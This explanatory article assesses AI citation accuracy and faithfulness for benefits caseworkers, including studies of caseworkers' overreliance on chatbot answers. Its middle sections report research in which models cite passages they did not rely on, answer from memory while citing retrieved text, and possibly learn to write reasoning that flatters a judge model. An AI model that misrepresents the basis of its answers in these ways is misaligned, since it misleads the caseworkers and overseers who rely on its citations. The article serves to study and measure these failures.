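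Three of the four statements have full support, so recall is 3/4 = 0.75. Four of the five citations are good, so precision is 4/5 = 0.80. The client loses $40 of her $55 deduction because of the mistake about transport, but both scores would be the same if the unsupported statement had been the harmless one about diets.

The scores also depend on the grader's definitions. The grading instructions in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) accept a citation if it supports some key points of the statement. The last citation would probably pass under that rule, because the cited passage contains the $35 subtraction, and precision would rise to 1.00. The instructions also give an uncited factual claim a recall score of zero, whereas a grader who looked only at cited statements would not count it. A supplier's claim of "90 percent citation accuracy" is therefore hard to interpret unless the supplier also explains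 what it counted.

### Measured rates

Earlier measurements already showed that retrieval removes fabricated sources more easily than unsupported claims. Stanford HAI reported that four of five models tested on medical questions produced many invalid web addresses. The fifth, a version of GPT-4 that searched the web first, did not have this problem, but its sources failed to support up to 30 percent of its statements. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) similarly found in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* that about 30 percent of statements from GPT-4o with web search lacked support, and that nearly half of its responses contained at least one unsupported statement. Newer models have replaced both GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so these figures are historical.

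In law, the best-known figures come from a study by Magesh and colleagues. Qian and colleagues cite it as finding that commercial legal research tools with retrieval still hallucinated on at least 17 percent of queries. According to *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026), the study counted both invented sources and "misgrounded" answers, which cite a real source that does not support the claim.

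Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write research reports from the web. For the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94 percent of the links worked and over 80 percent of the cited pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39 to 77 percent of the claims. More searching reduced support, which fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 as the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150.

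Other studies report much better results. According to *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), Xu and colleagues classified about 11 percent of 98,020 claims as insufficiently supported. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78 percent for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94 percent for Claude with search.

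The results vary partly because the tests used different methods. Onweller and colleagues applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, and counted a claim as unsupported when their grading model was uncertain, both of which lower the measured rate of support. None of these tests used a small collection of vetted manuals, where support may well be better, so an office would have to test its own tool on its own questions.

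The closest recent measurement for benefits, Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), scores whole answers. It tests general-purpose models on 230 questions about SNAP, each with about seven criteria that policy experts validated. On 12 October 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 5, met 76.93 percent of the criteria. A language model grades the answers and agreed with the experts on 80.6 percent of a sample of 124 criteria, so a gap of a few points between two models may not reflect a real difference.

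In the original study from June, web search alone raised the average from 28.2 to 32.7 percent. Letting the model ask the client follow-up questions, without search, raised it to 52.7 percent. Many of the wrong answers evidently came from missing facts about the client. For example, a system with the right passage on medical deductions can quote the rule correctly, but it can't determine whether the rule applies to a client without asking her age.

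### Using a second model to check support

Reading every cited passage takes time, so some developers use another model to check citations. Verma tested 14 model configurations on real citations from US court opinions and briefs, some of which he had altered. When he substituted an unrelated case, the models detected the error 93 to 100 percent of the time. When he changed only the page number, they detected 37 to 61 percent of the errors in opinions and 52 to 83 percent in briefs. They tended to treat a page on the same topic as support for the claim. A checker with this tendency would probably miss the faulty citation in the client's answer, since the $35 rule is also about medical deductions.

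Stricter checkers raise more false alarms. On court opinions, GPT-4o caught about 61 percent of the wrong pages but rejected 35 percent of the valid citations. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 37 percent of the wrong pages and rejected only 4 percent of the valid citations. Newer models may do better. Verma left out statutes and regulations, which caseworkers cite most.

Qian and colleagues got more encouraging results from a model that checks an answer claim by claim. It receives the question, the retrieved passages and the finished draft, but not the reasoning behind the draft. Measured against the judgments of two law-trained annotators on 148 statements, 80 percent of its warnings were right, and it caught 88 percent of the poorly supported claims. But when the researchers used its verdicts to decide whether a draft had to be rewritten, the share of correct answers with traceable citations fell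 from 70.8 to 48.1 percent, because repeated rewriting made the drafts worse. The warnings are probably more useful to a human reviewer, who can check the flagged claims first.

### A wrong answer with genuine quotations

Suppose the caseworker now writes: "My client is 62. She pays $50 a month for medical care and $40 for rides to the doctor. What can she deduct?" The search returns the general rule on medical deductions but misses the passage on transport. The chatbot answers that people aged 60 or over can deduct medical costs above $35 a month, so the client can deduct $15 of the $50 she pays for medical care.

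Every quotation under this answer is genuine and supports the statement it is attached to, so citation recall and precision are both 1.00. The correct deduction is still $55. Recall and precision count only the statements in the answer, so an omission cannot lower them. This answer scores higher than the earlier one, even though the earlier one mentioned transport and gave the caseworker something to check.

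A search can miss a passage that is worded differently from the query. The caseworker wrote "rides to the doctor", while the regulation is about transportation to obtain medical treatment. Sapru (2026), in *The Vocabulary Gap Is an Equity Gap*, tested this effect on 51 passages of US benefits rules. He wrote 25 questions twice, once in official language and once in everyday words, and ran them through search methods that match terms. With the most common method, the right passage was among the top five results for all 25 official versions but only 11 of the everyday ones. A small dictionary that translated phrases such as "food stamps" into official terms raised the everyday figure to 20. Since Sapru wrote both the questions and the dictionary, this improvement is a best case. He did not test embeddings, which developers use partly to handle such differences in wording.

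A reviewer should look for omissions by starting from the file, because checking the quotations cannot find them. The client's costs come to $90 and the answer accounts for $50, so the reviewer should ask about the other $40. A separate question about transport will probably retrieve the missing passage, and reading the rest of the cited section of the regulation will also reveal it.

It also helps if the system displays every passage it retrieved, including those it did not cite. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* argues that users need enough information to judge why the system selected its sources and whether omissions affect the answer. With the full list, users can tell whether the search missed the transport passage or the model received it but left it out of the answer. In the second case, rewording the question may not help.

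Claims that something is absent need particular care. In an example from Qian and colleagues, a clause about sharing revenue was cited for the claim that a contract did not address ownership of intellectual property. The clause was real, but it could not show what the rest of the contract lacked. Similarly, a reviewer checking the claim "The rules do not allow transport" has to search the whole rule unless the cited passage expressly excludes transport.

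### Outdated rules, conflicting sources and misread pages

*Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) points out that a system that retrieves an old version of a provision can give an answer that is faithful to that text but completely wrong about the law on the date in question. Suppose the client's state has just adopted a flat $135 medical deduction, like New Hampshire's, but the chatbot still has the old manual. It will correctly calculate a deduction of $55 from the old text, which is $80 less than the client should get.

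The reviewer has to compare the effective date of the cited passage with the month the decision covers. The newest version isn't always the right one, because an appeal may concern benefits from last year. Griffin says in Route Fifty that Nava's chatbot can flag content that may be out of date. Nava also lets caseworkers comment on answers, and one of its screenshots shows the comment "policy is out-of-date". Such comments help the next caseworker only if someone replaces the document.

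Two current sources can also disagree, or seem to. Federal rules let each state choose when to remove unused SNAP benefits from a client's card: after 274 days without account activity, or 274 days after issuing the benefits, regardless of any purchases since. Vals AI publishes a sample conversation about Missouri, which uses the second method according to the test's notes. The model found the federal rule and a memo urging states to adopt the second method. It did not find which method Missouri had chosen, and it told the user that it could not confirm this. Another system might have quoted the description of the first method and told the client that a small purchase would protect her balance.

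When sources conflict, the reviewer has to establish which one governs this client in this state, and the similarity score does not help with that. If a federal passage offers states a choice, the reviewer should check the state's own rule or, if the state has not published it, ask the state's policy unit. The case note should name the source the office followed and the one it rejected.

Scanned documents cause errors before any search begins. Suppose the client's $40 transport receipt is smudged and the OCR software reads it as $10. The model extracts "$10", and a check like the Default Assistant's approves the quotation because it matches the stored text, which contains the same misreading. The client's deduction then comes out at $25, even though the rule and the arithmetic are correct. The citation leads to the right receipt, so a reviewer can catch the error by comparing the amount with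 the scanned image, which takes a few seconds if the citation links to the page. If the image is too poor to read, the office has to ask the client or the transport company for another copy.

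## Does a citation show what the model relied on?

Suppose the chatbot tells the caseworker that only medical costs above $35 a month count, and cites the federal regulation. The regulation sets that threshold, so the citation supports the statement. But the model could have produced "$35" from memory and then picked a passage that contains the same number, and the caseworker would see the same sentence and link.

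Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, define a citation as faithful if the system retrieved the cited document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. They use the term "post-rationalisation" for citing a document that had no such effect. Measures of citation support do not test for this effect. In the paper's example, a model says that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document that says so. The citation is correct, but the model might well have given the same answer without the document.

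A citation cannot be faithful if the system writes its answer first and then searches for sources to attach, because those sources cannot have influenced the answer. In Nava's chatbot, the model receives the passages before it writes, although nothing forces it to use them. The Default Assistant goes further by giving the model only extracts that the software has located in the file, but the model can still draw on what it learned in training.

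### Planting words in the wrong passage

Wallat and colleagues also ran the first test for post-rationalisation. They used Command R+, which Cohere built for retrieval and which has 104 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They took short phrases from the model's answers, appended them to other documents and asked the questions again. When the altered document was a random one, 12 percent of the new answers that repeated the phrase cited it. The figure was 57 percent for documents that the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55 percent for documents it had cited for something else. The researchers did not run a comparison without the planted phrases, so the model might have cited some of these documents anyway.

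Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added that control. Their test works as follows:

1. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, answers a question from five retrieved passages and ends each sentence with one citation.
2. Software picks the four consecutive words with the most characters from one of those sentences and appends them to a retrieved passage that the model did not cite for it.
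3. The model answers again from the altered passages, with the same prompt and no randomness in its choice of words.
4. Software finds the sentence in the new answer that best matches the original one and checks whether it now cites the altered passage.
5. The researchers subtract the rate at which the model cites that passage for that sentence when nobody has planted anything.

In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the Ledger article was still among the passages.

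In this version of the test, the control rate must be zero because, without the four extra words, the model receives its original input and repeats its original answer, which did not cite that passage for that sentence. Another version shows why a control is needed. The researchers planted words in passages that the model had already cited for a different sentence, and counted a citation of the passage anywhere in the new answer. The rate was 79 to 90 percent, which would look alarming without the control rate of 100 percent for comparison.

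The main version gave these results for the baseline model:

| Dataset | Source of passages | Sentences tested | Citations that moved | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | Wikipedia | 371 | 52 | 14.0% |
| QAMPARI | Wikipedia | 319 | 29 | 9.1% |
| HAGRID | Wikipedia | 433 | 64 | 14.8% |
| RAGTruth | Web | 864 | 25 | 2.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan sum up the Wikipedia results as roughly one citation in seven, but on QAMPARI it was one in eleven. The rate depends so much on the documents that a figure from one collection is a poor guide to the rate in another.

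They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by reinforcement learning, with rewards mainly for correct final answers. This training did not measurably improve the citations. The agents' rates differed from the baseline by −1.6 to +4.3 percentage points, and the only statistically significant difference was a 3.0-point increase for one agent on RAGTruth.

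However, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 7 percentage points or more. For the agent Search-R1 on NQ, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of 6.9 points to a rise of 4.2, so training might have nearly halved the rate of 14 percent without the study detecting it. Khan and Bhuyan's claim that such training teaches a model "nothing about citing honestly" is therefore too strong. The agents also had to work from five fixed passages, though they were trained to run their own searches.

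### What the planting test measures

The planting test measures how easily a few matching words attract a citation, not how often ordinary citations are unfaithful. In the Ledger example, the model may have taken the name from the Ledger article the first time, in which case its original citation was faithful. The test would also fail to detect a model that answered every question from memory and always cited the best article. The true rate of unfaithful citations on NQ could therefore be higher or lower than 14 percent.

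Khan and Bhuyan also concede that the citations may have moved because the models were told to answer only from the passages, and citing the cartoon summary follows that instruction once the words are in it. They did not check a sample by hand to see how often this explanation applies. They always planted the words at the end of a passage, so position may also have affected the citations. The models are small and derive from one released in 2024, so an office should not expect the same rates from a current commercial system.

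### Changing a fact in the passages

A more direct test is to change a fact. In the running case, a tester could replace $35 with $50 in every retrieved passage and ask the question again. If the answer changes to $50, the model relied on the passages. If it stays at $35, the model answered from memory.

*Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) ran this test on six open models with between 0.5 and 15 billion parameters. The share of answers that came from memory ranged from 1.2 percent for the smallest model to 15.7 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. Among the five Qwen2.5 models, the share generally rose with size and reached 13.3 percent in the largest. In the four models with at least 3 billion parameters, 89 to 100 percent of the statements from memory carried a citation, about the same as for statements from the passages.

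These rates depend on how implausible the false value is. For the largest Qwen model, the rate was 8.5 percent when the researchers moved a date by two to five years and 17.6 percent when they moved it by 120 years or more. In about a quarter of all its cases, this model gave the altered value but also mentioned the value it had learned and flagged the source as seemingly wrong, which is what a caseworker would want to see. The researchers counted these answers as coming from the passages. Excluding them raises the model's rate from 13.3 to 20 percent (56 of 280).

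A software checker that read the cited passages to see whether they supported the answers could not tell the two kinds of answer apart. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. Abbas and colleagues say this is because a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer. That probably happens in ordinary use, but it doesn't explain this result, because the altered passages no longer contained the remembered value. A person comparing the number in the answer with the number in the passage would have seen the mismatch, so the checker performed badly. Unaltered passages would have contained the remembered value, so there would have been no mismatch to find.

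Newer commercial models may follow the text more closely when it contradicts what they have learned. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna on short texts about ordinary people who shared a celebrity's name. The models had to label the person's occupation, age, country and gender from the text alone. When the text contradicted the facts about the celebrity, none of the models used the remembered facts. But the evidence is mixed. *MemoReason* (2026), which compares factual documents with fictitious counterparts, reports that all nine of its models did worse on one type of fictitious question, six of them significantly, but that alone does not prove they copied facts from memory.

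Wang and Song found that when the text did not state the person's occupation, GPT-5.6 Luna gave the celebrity's occupation 17 percentage points more often if the text used the celebrity's name than if it used an invented one, although its instructions were to answer "cannot determine". Of the labels it filled in from memory, 98.6 percent were true of the celebrity, so a fact-check would have passed them. Promising a bonus for specific answers made the problem worse, and a one-sentence reminder that the person might only share the celebrity's name removed it.

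The study did not involve citations, and few benefits clients share a celebrity's name. But SNAP rules are public, so a model may have learned several states' versions. If the search misses the passage on transport, a model that fills gaps in this way could supply another state's rule or last year's. Instructing the model to always give the caseworker a definite answer might make this more likely.

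### How a model decides to cite

These tests examine only the model's inputs and outputs. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) examines the internal workings of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers ran each question twice, once with a document that answered it ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda") and once with an irrelevant document. After giving the answer, the model tended to open a citation bracket in the first run and to end the sentence in the second. The researchers then copied internal values from one run into the other, one location at a time, and measured how far each copy shifted the model towards or away from citing.

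The word "Uganda" in the question was one of the locations that mattered most. Although the question was identical in both runs, copying the values at that word was enough to restore or break the citation. The researchers conclude that the model had matched the name in the question with the same name in the document. If the model had cited the document because it took the answer from it, one would expect the values at the answer, "Kampala", to be among the most decisive, but they were not.

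The researchers could also change whether the model gave citations, with little effect on its answers. By strengthening the components they had identified, they restored over 90 percent of missing citations. They suggest that citing can be a separate process that runs alongside answering and relies on shallow cues such as matching names. This would help explain why a few planted words can move a citation. But they did not trace how the model produces its answers, so they cannot show that the two processes are separate. They also located these components using one small model and one document at a time.

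### Explanations that a model writes about itself

Many systems also give reasons in words. The chatbot might write: "The client is 62, so she counts as elderly. Her costs are $90. Subtracting $35 leaves $55." Each step is correct and the caseworker can check it, but the model may have reached $55 in some other way. Wallat and colleagues regard citations that a model writes along with its answer as one kind of self-explanation. Whether the explanation shows what caused the answer is a question for both these citations and written reasoning.

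Researchers can test it in the same way, by changing a step. *LIFT* (2025) replaces one step of the reasoning with a false statement and measures how much less likely the original answer becomes. The score is the logarithm of the answer's probability with the original step minus the logarithm of its probability with the altered step. Suppose the model gives "$55" with a probability of 0.90, and a tester changes the second step to "Her costs are $70". If the probability falls to 0.09, the score is 2.3 and the answer depended heavily on that step, whereas a fall to 0.88 gives a score of 0.02 and means the answer hardly depended on it.

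Written reasoning can improve a model's answer even if it does not explain how the model reached that answer. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) finds two reasons why models recall more facts when they write out their reasoning first. Recalling related facts helps a model find the right one, so the content of the reasoning does matter. Producing extra text also lets the model do further computation that does not appear in the words. Showing that a chatbot answers better with written reasoning therefore does not show that the reasoning accurately describes how the chatbot reached its answers, so a supplier would need separate evidence for that.

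In *Beyond Correctness*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to train search agents to make better use of evidence in their reasoning. They used a language model to judge whether the agents' reasoning drew on the documents they had just retrieved. Search-R1's reasoning did so only 56 percent of the time on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several documents. When they added a reward for using the documents, the average over seven datasets rose from 61 to 70 percent and the answers became slightly more accurate. But the same model supplied the reward and scored the results, so the agents may partly have learned to write reasoning that it scored highly.

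In *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write a plan, a list of documents, its reasoning and an answer. On the hardest of three datasets, the share of outputs that a judge model found consistent and supported rose from 58 to 84 percent. Training that rewarded only the format, the correct documents and the correct answer had already raised the share to 82 percent, so most of the gain did not depend on rewarding faithfulness. This suggests that developers should reward correct citations as well as correct answers. Liu and colleagues say that their "faithfulness" describes the written reasoning and its support in the documents, and they do not claim it recovers the model's actual computation.

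Such training is still useful to caseworkers because it produces reasoning that is easier to check against the file, whether or not that reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer.

### When the actual cause matters

The caseworker doesn't need a faithful citation to justify the client's deduction. She can open the regulation, check the receipts and record $55, even if the model took the threshold from memory and added the link afterwards.

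Whether a model relied on the cited passage starts to matter when the rule changes. Suppose the threshold rises from $35 to $40 and the office replaces the regulation in the chatbot's collection. A model that takes the figure from the retrieved passage will use $40, but one that answers from memory may keep using $35 while linking to the new regulation. Checking whether the citation supported the answer could not have distinguished the two models before the change, because both gave the same answers.

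A caseworker who opens the link will notice the error and correct the client's deduction to $50. Her supervisor still has to find out who else received a wrong answer. If the search returned an old manual page, the error affects the answers based on that page, and removing the page solves the problem. If the model ignored the new passage, any answer about the threshold since it changed may be wrong, including answers that cite the right regulation. Replacing documents will not fix this, so the office or its supplier has to change the instructions or the model.

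An office can look for this problem in advance with a copy of its document collection. It can change the threshold to a nearby figure in every passage and heading, ask about it in several wordings, and count how often the old figure comes back. Abbas and colleagues at first left the passage titles unchanged, which roughly doubled the rates they measured. The office should then remove the passages on the threshold to see whether the chatbot says it doesn't know.

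Such a test shows how the current system behaves. To explain a past answer, the office also needs the version of the model that gave it and the passages that version received. If the supplier has since replaced the model, the caseworker can still use the regulation to correct this client's deduction, but the supervisor may have to recheck every answer about the threshold given since the rule changed.

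## Do people with cited sources catch more wrong outputs?

A caseworker who opens the cited regulation will see that the threshold is now $40, but the citation won't help the client if nobody opens it. To test whether citations help people catch wrong outputs, researchers would have to show people the same outputs, some of them wrong, with and without sources, and count how many wrong ones they reject. One large experiment did this, but with members of the public and trivia questions. Studies of caseworkers and court reviewers have mostly compared a tool with no tool, or asked users what they thought of it.

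### The same answers with and without sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked each of 308 US adults eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Participants saw a response from "Theta", a fictitious language model, before answering each question. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, half came with links to three web pages, and half came with a paragraph of explanation. Every participant saw all eight combinations of these features.

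The table gives the share of participants' own answers that were correct. When Theta was wrong, a correct participant must have rejected its answer.

| What came with Theta's answer | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Sources on their own helped people reject ten more wrong answers in every hundred, but people still accepted more than two-thirds of the wrong answers. Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answer whether it was right or wrong. With the format in the last row of the table, which is closest to that of Nava's chatbot, people rejected 23.1 percent of the wrong answers, hardly more than the 21.8 percent they rejected when Theta gave a single sentence with no support.

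The sources also made people more confident in their answers. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, participants' average confidence was 4.92 out of 7 without sources and 5.43 with them, although most of their answers were incorrect.

A caseworker might do better than these participants. Kim and colleagues picked questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot had answered correctly, so many participants probably already found the wrong answers plausible. But the linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate, which is better than an office would expect from the measurements of citation support.

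Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, which participants could notice without clicking anything. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million. Participants rejected 30.3 percent of the wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 16.7 percent when it was consistent. In the running case, if the chatbot restated the client's costs as $90 and then subtracted $35 from $50, the caseworker would have a similar opportunity to notice the mistake.

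### How often people open a source

Participants in Kim's experiment opened at least one source in 318 of the 1,232 cases where they had the option, or 26 percent. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source and 45 opened at least one every time. Participants opened sources about as often for right answers as for wrong ones, so they were not choosing the doubtful cases to check.

People who opened a cited source rejected 37.0 percent of the wrong answers, compared with 24.2 percent for people who did not. Part of the difference may be because careful people are more likely to open sources. People who opened a source still accepted most of the wrong answers. They also spent about twice as long on the question (2.11 minutes instead of 1.08), and an extra minute is a long time for a benefits worker with a caller on hold.

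*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) compared several chatbots and also found low rates, with users hovering over or clicking on references less than 25 percent of the time on every one. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22 percent for hovering and 12 percent for clicking. Users' satisfaction stayed high even with chatbots whose references were less accurate.

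People may trust an answer more because it has a citation. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Participants saw no citations, one or five. Some got citations from a web search for pages relevant to the answer, and others got random links from earlier participants' questions. Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five.

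The evidence that relevant citations raise trust is stronger than the evidence for the paper's best-known finding, that even random citations do. In the statistical model, a relevant citation added 0.394 points, while a random one added 0.268 fewer, a gain of only 0.126 over no citation. The paper reports no test of that gain, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the two estimates used to calculate it. The model also treats each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people, which probably makes the results look more precise than they are.

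In an experiment by Ding and colleagues, participants checked only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8 percent), and a check meant only holding the mouse over the citation number to see the web address. When people checked random citations, they trusted the answers about as much as answers without citations. The researchers did not grade the chatbot's answers, so the experiment cannot show whether anyone caught an error.

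People check more when it takes less effort. In a fact-checking study, *Show me the evidence* (2026), the documents appeared on the task screen beside the claim and the AI's verdict. About two-thirds of participants opened all of them, and almost everyone opened at least one per claim. The paper suggests this was partly because they did not have to leave the page. Being watched may matter too. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues had 16 people think aloud while working with ChatGPT. They opened sources 63.8 percent of the time. An office that observes its staff during a pilot may therefore see more checking than it will later.

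Checking is more efficient when people focus on the wrong outputs. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested different ways of showing users how uncertain a model is. With one of these displays, people clicked on links in 20.4 percent of trials with a wrong answer and 11.8 percent of trials with a right one. Without any display, the study found no significant difference. Even with the display, people left the links unopened for about four in five wrong answers.

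### What people can see when they check

Opening a source leads to a correction only if the reader recognises the error. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested this step in *To Believe or Not To Believe*. Participants' only task was to judge answers that an AI system had extracted from three articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. The researchers had made about 30 percent of the answers wrong. One group checked each answer against the full article, and another against the three paragraphs that best matched it. A third group read a language model's explanation of why the answer was appropriate.

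Both the paragraphs and the explanations saved time. People judged the answers about as accurately with the paragraphs as with the full article, but they missed more errors with the explanations. This was a hard test for explanations because the researchers had told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, and it only sometimes objected. But a chatbot explaining its own answers will usually justify them too.

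Irons and colleagues suggest that the full document may be better for complicated answers. Their software searched for paragraphs using the words of the AI's answer, so it could miss information that the answer left out. In the running case, a search based on the $15 answer would probably return the $35 rule again and miss the passage on transport.

### Court reviewers with a citing assistant

The Default Assistant shows quotations below each recommendation, so a reviewer can read them without opening anything. Worledge and colleagues randomly assigned 66 law students to review debt cases with or without it. After 80 minutes of training, each student received 12 cases and had ten minutes per case to mark the legal requirements as satisfied or not. The researchers compared 217 reviews from each group with the majority labels of three annotators.

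Averaged across requirements, students with the assistant were 4.9 percentage points more accurate and took 25.9 percent less time, saving 12.6 seconds per requirement. They gained most where they would otherwise have had to search many pages. Accuracy on the date of the last payment and the limitation period rose from 78 to 88 percent.

A reviewer can improve accuracy by rejecting more defective papers or by accepting more sound ones. The paper gives the share of defects that each group caught, which translates into these numbers:

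| Requirement | Defects | Caught without assistant | Caught with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and limitation period | 35 | 32 | 34 |
| Debtor's address | 24 | 18 | 16 |
| Request matches the complaint | 19 | 11 | 18 |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 17 | 14 | 13 |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Agreement to the debt | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All | 105 | 81 | 87 |

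The assisted group caught six more defects in total, but it caught seven more on a single requirement, whether the request matches the complaint. On all the other requirements combined, it caught 69 and the unassisted group caught 70. It caught fewer defects in the debtor's address and the balance, but the differences were only two cases and one case, so they could easily be due to chance.

Much of the gain in accuracy therefore came from fewer false alarms. When students without the assistant rejected a case over the last payment date or limitation period, they were right 42 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for students with it. Fewer false alarms mean fewer valid claims are held up, but this improvement is separate from catching more defects.

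These defects were also in the plaintiffs' papers, and a student could catch one by following a correct recommendation. The paper does not report how often students overruled the assistant when it was wrong, which would show whether they caught its own mistakes. There is some indirect evidence that they did. Students with the assistant were more accurate than the assistant alone on four of the seven requirements, equal on two and less accurate on one, so on some requirements they must have corrected more of its mistakes than they added of their own.

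The trial cannot show whether the quotations made this possible, because no group received the recommendations without the quotations. Since the recommendations were right 86 to 98 percent of the time, students might have done just as well by following them without reading any quotations.

The results could be better or worse in a real court. Staff may eventually start accepting recommendations without reading the evidence, which a four-hour study would not reveal. But the court has more room for improvement than the students did. In a sample of 100 requests for default judgment, six had major defects, yet the court had rejected none of the 100 on the grounds that the researchers reviewed. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study at the court before it adopts the assistant permanently.

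### Caseworkers with uncited suggestions

In the SNAP experiment, Gosciak and colleagues gave 125 caseworkers 45 multiple-choice questions. They randomly assigned 31 caseworkers to answer unaided and 94 to see a chatbot suggestion, without sources, next to each question. The researchers prepared the suggestions in advance so they could set the share of correct ones at ten levels between 53 and 100 percent. They also asked participants not to look anything up.

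Unaided caseworkers got 49 percent of the questions right. The questions were meant to be hard, since they came from errors found in SNAP quality control. The average score was 27 points higher with the best suggestions, which were 96 to 100 percent correct, and 8 points higher with the worst, which were 53 to 73 percent correct.

These averages include a good deal of overreliance, with many caseworkers giving up answers they would have got right on their own. On 35 questions for which the researchers had both correct and incorrect suggestions, unaided caseworkers were right 38 percent of the time. Accuracy rose to 73 percent with a correct suggestion and fell 18 points below the unaided rate with an incorrect one. Incorrect suggestions did the most damage on easy questions, where they cut accuracy by about two-thirds.

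The harm from a bad chatbot thus depends on what the caseworker already knows. On easy questions, unaided caseworkers were right about 75 percent of the time, and a correct suggestion raised this only to about 85 percent. A chatbot would have to be right on roughly four out of five such questions to help more than it hurt, though this estimate is based on only four easy questions. Nava's chatbot, which scored 76 percent on open-ended questions, would be close to that threshold. On hard questions, where unaided caseworkers scored 22 percent, even a mediocre chatbot would help.

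The opposite mistake, underreliance, is rejecting a correct output. When every chatbot suggestion was correct, caseworkers got only 65 percent of the hard questions right. Across all questions, their scores began to fall behind the chatbot's when its accuracy reached about 80 percent, and the gap widened above 90 percent.

Overreliance and underreliance may both happen because caseworkers can't tell good suggestions from bad ones. The correlation of 0.04 between perceived and actual accuracy suggests this. Caseworkers also reported following about 70 percent of the suggestions, and their rate of agreement did not change significantly with the quality of the chatbot. An office that only warns its staff to be more sceptical could therefore reduce overreliance but increase underreliance.

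Citations could in principle help caseworkers both reject wrong suggestions and accept correct ones, because they could check each suggestion against the cited rule. Gosciak and colleagues recommend exploring verbatim quotations from policy documents for this reason, and they were already studying whether citations improve caseworkers' accuracy. No results from that follow-up appear to be public yet. They point out that checking takes time and motivation. In their experiment, caseworkers spent a median of 37 seconds on a question with a suggestion and 38 seconds without one, and 37 percent failed a check that they had read the instructions closely.

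Nava's pilot comes closest to a field test of citations with benefits caseworkers. Chen, Esposito and colleagues report in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers* that 61 caseworkers at six organisations had access to a chatbot that cites its sources for 14 weeks. About 65 percent used it, averaging 14 prompts each, or one a week, and use declined over time. Evidence that it made the work easier was inconclusive.

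Nava also estimates that the chatbot improves caseworkers' accuracy by 40 percent on average. Nava bases this estimate on the experiment with prepared suggestions, which had no citations. Chen and colleagues' published summary does not report how often caseworkers in the pilot opened a source or rejected a wrong answer.

### What users think of a tool

The Home Office piloted both of its asylum tools in 2024, and only one gave references. The other, which summarised interviews, did not show where in the transcript its statements came from, because its designers wanted to keep the pilot technically simple. In the first phase, 60 decision-makers used the tool and 15 worked without it. In the second, 45 used it and 15 did not. Users reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32 percent, but some said they saved little time because the summary had no references. In the survey,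 77 percent said the tool helped them understand a case quickly, and 23 percent were not fully confident in it.

The pilot could not show whether decision-makers would catch a bad summary, because technical specialists had checked every summary beforehand and removed the 9 percent that were inaccurate or incomplete. This was the right way to protect applicants, but it also removed the outputs that would have revealed any overreliance. An office without specialists to check every summary would have to rely on its decision-makers to notice the bad ones.

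The policy search tool gave references, and decision-makers had to open the full country policy document before they could use the information. Fifty people used the tool and 30 worked without it. Users saved 37 minutes per case and said it gave sufficient information and references for 82 percent of their queries. The 82 percent figure measures how useful they found the answers, and an answer can seem sufficient even if it leaves out a paragraph that would have changed the decision.

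One pilot tested a tool that summarised a single interview, and the other tested a tool that searched a collection of policy documents. Different units ran them, so the results can't be used to compare tools with and without references. Of the users who answered the surveys, 65 percent wanted to keep the summary tool and 54 percent wanted to keep the search tool, which gave references. In a sample check, decisions were of similar quality with and without each tool, but the Home Office describes both pilots as small and says all the evaluation methods relied on self-reports.

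The Home Office looked for overreliance by asking users, and none of those interviewed about the summary tool felt it had influenced their decisions. This is weak evidence, because a decision-maker who doesn't notice that a summary omits an arrest has no reason to report that the omission influenced her.

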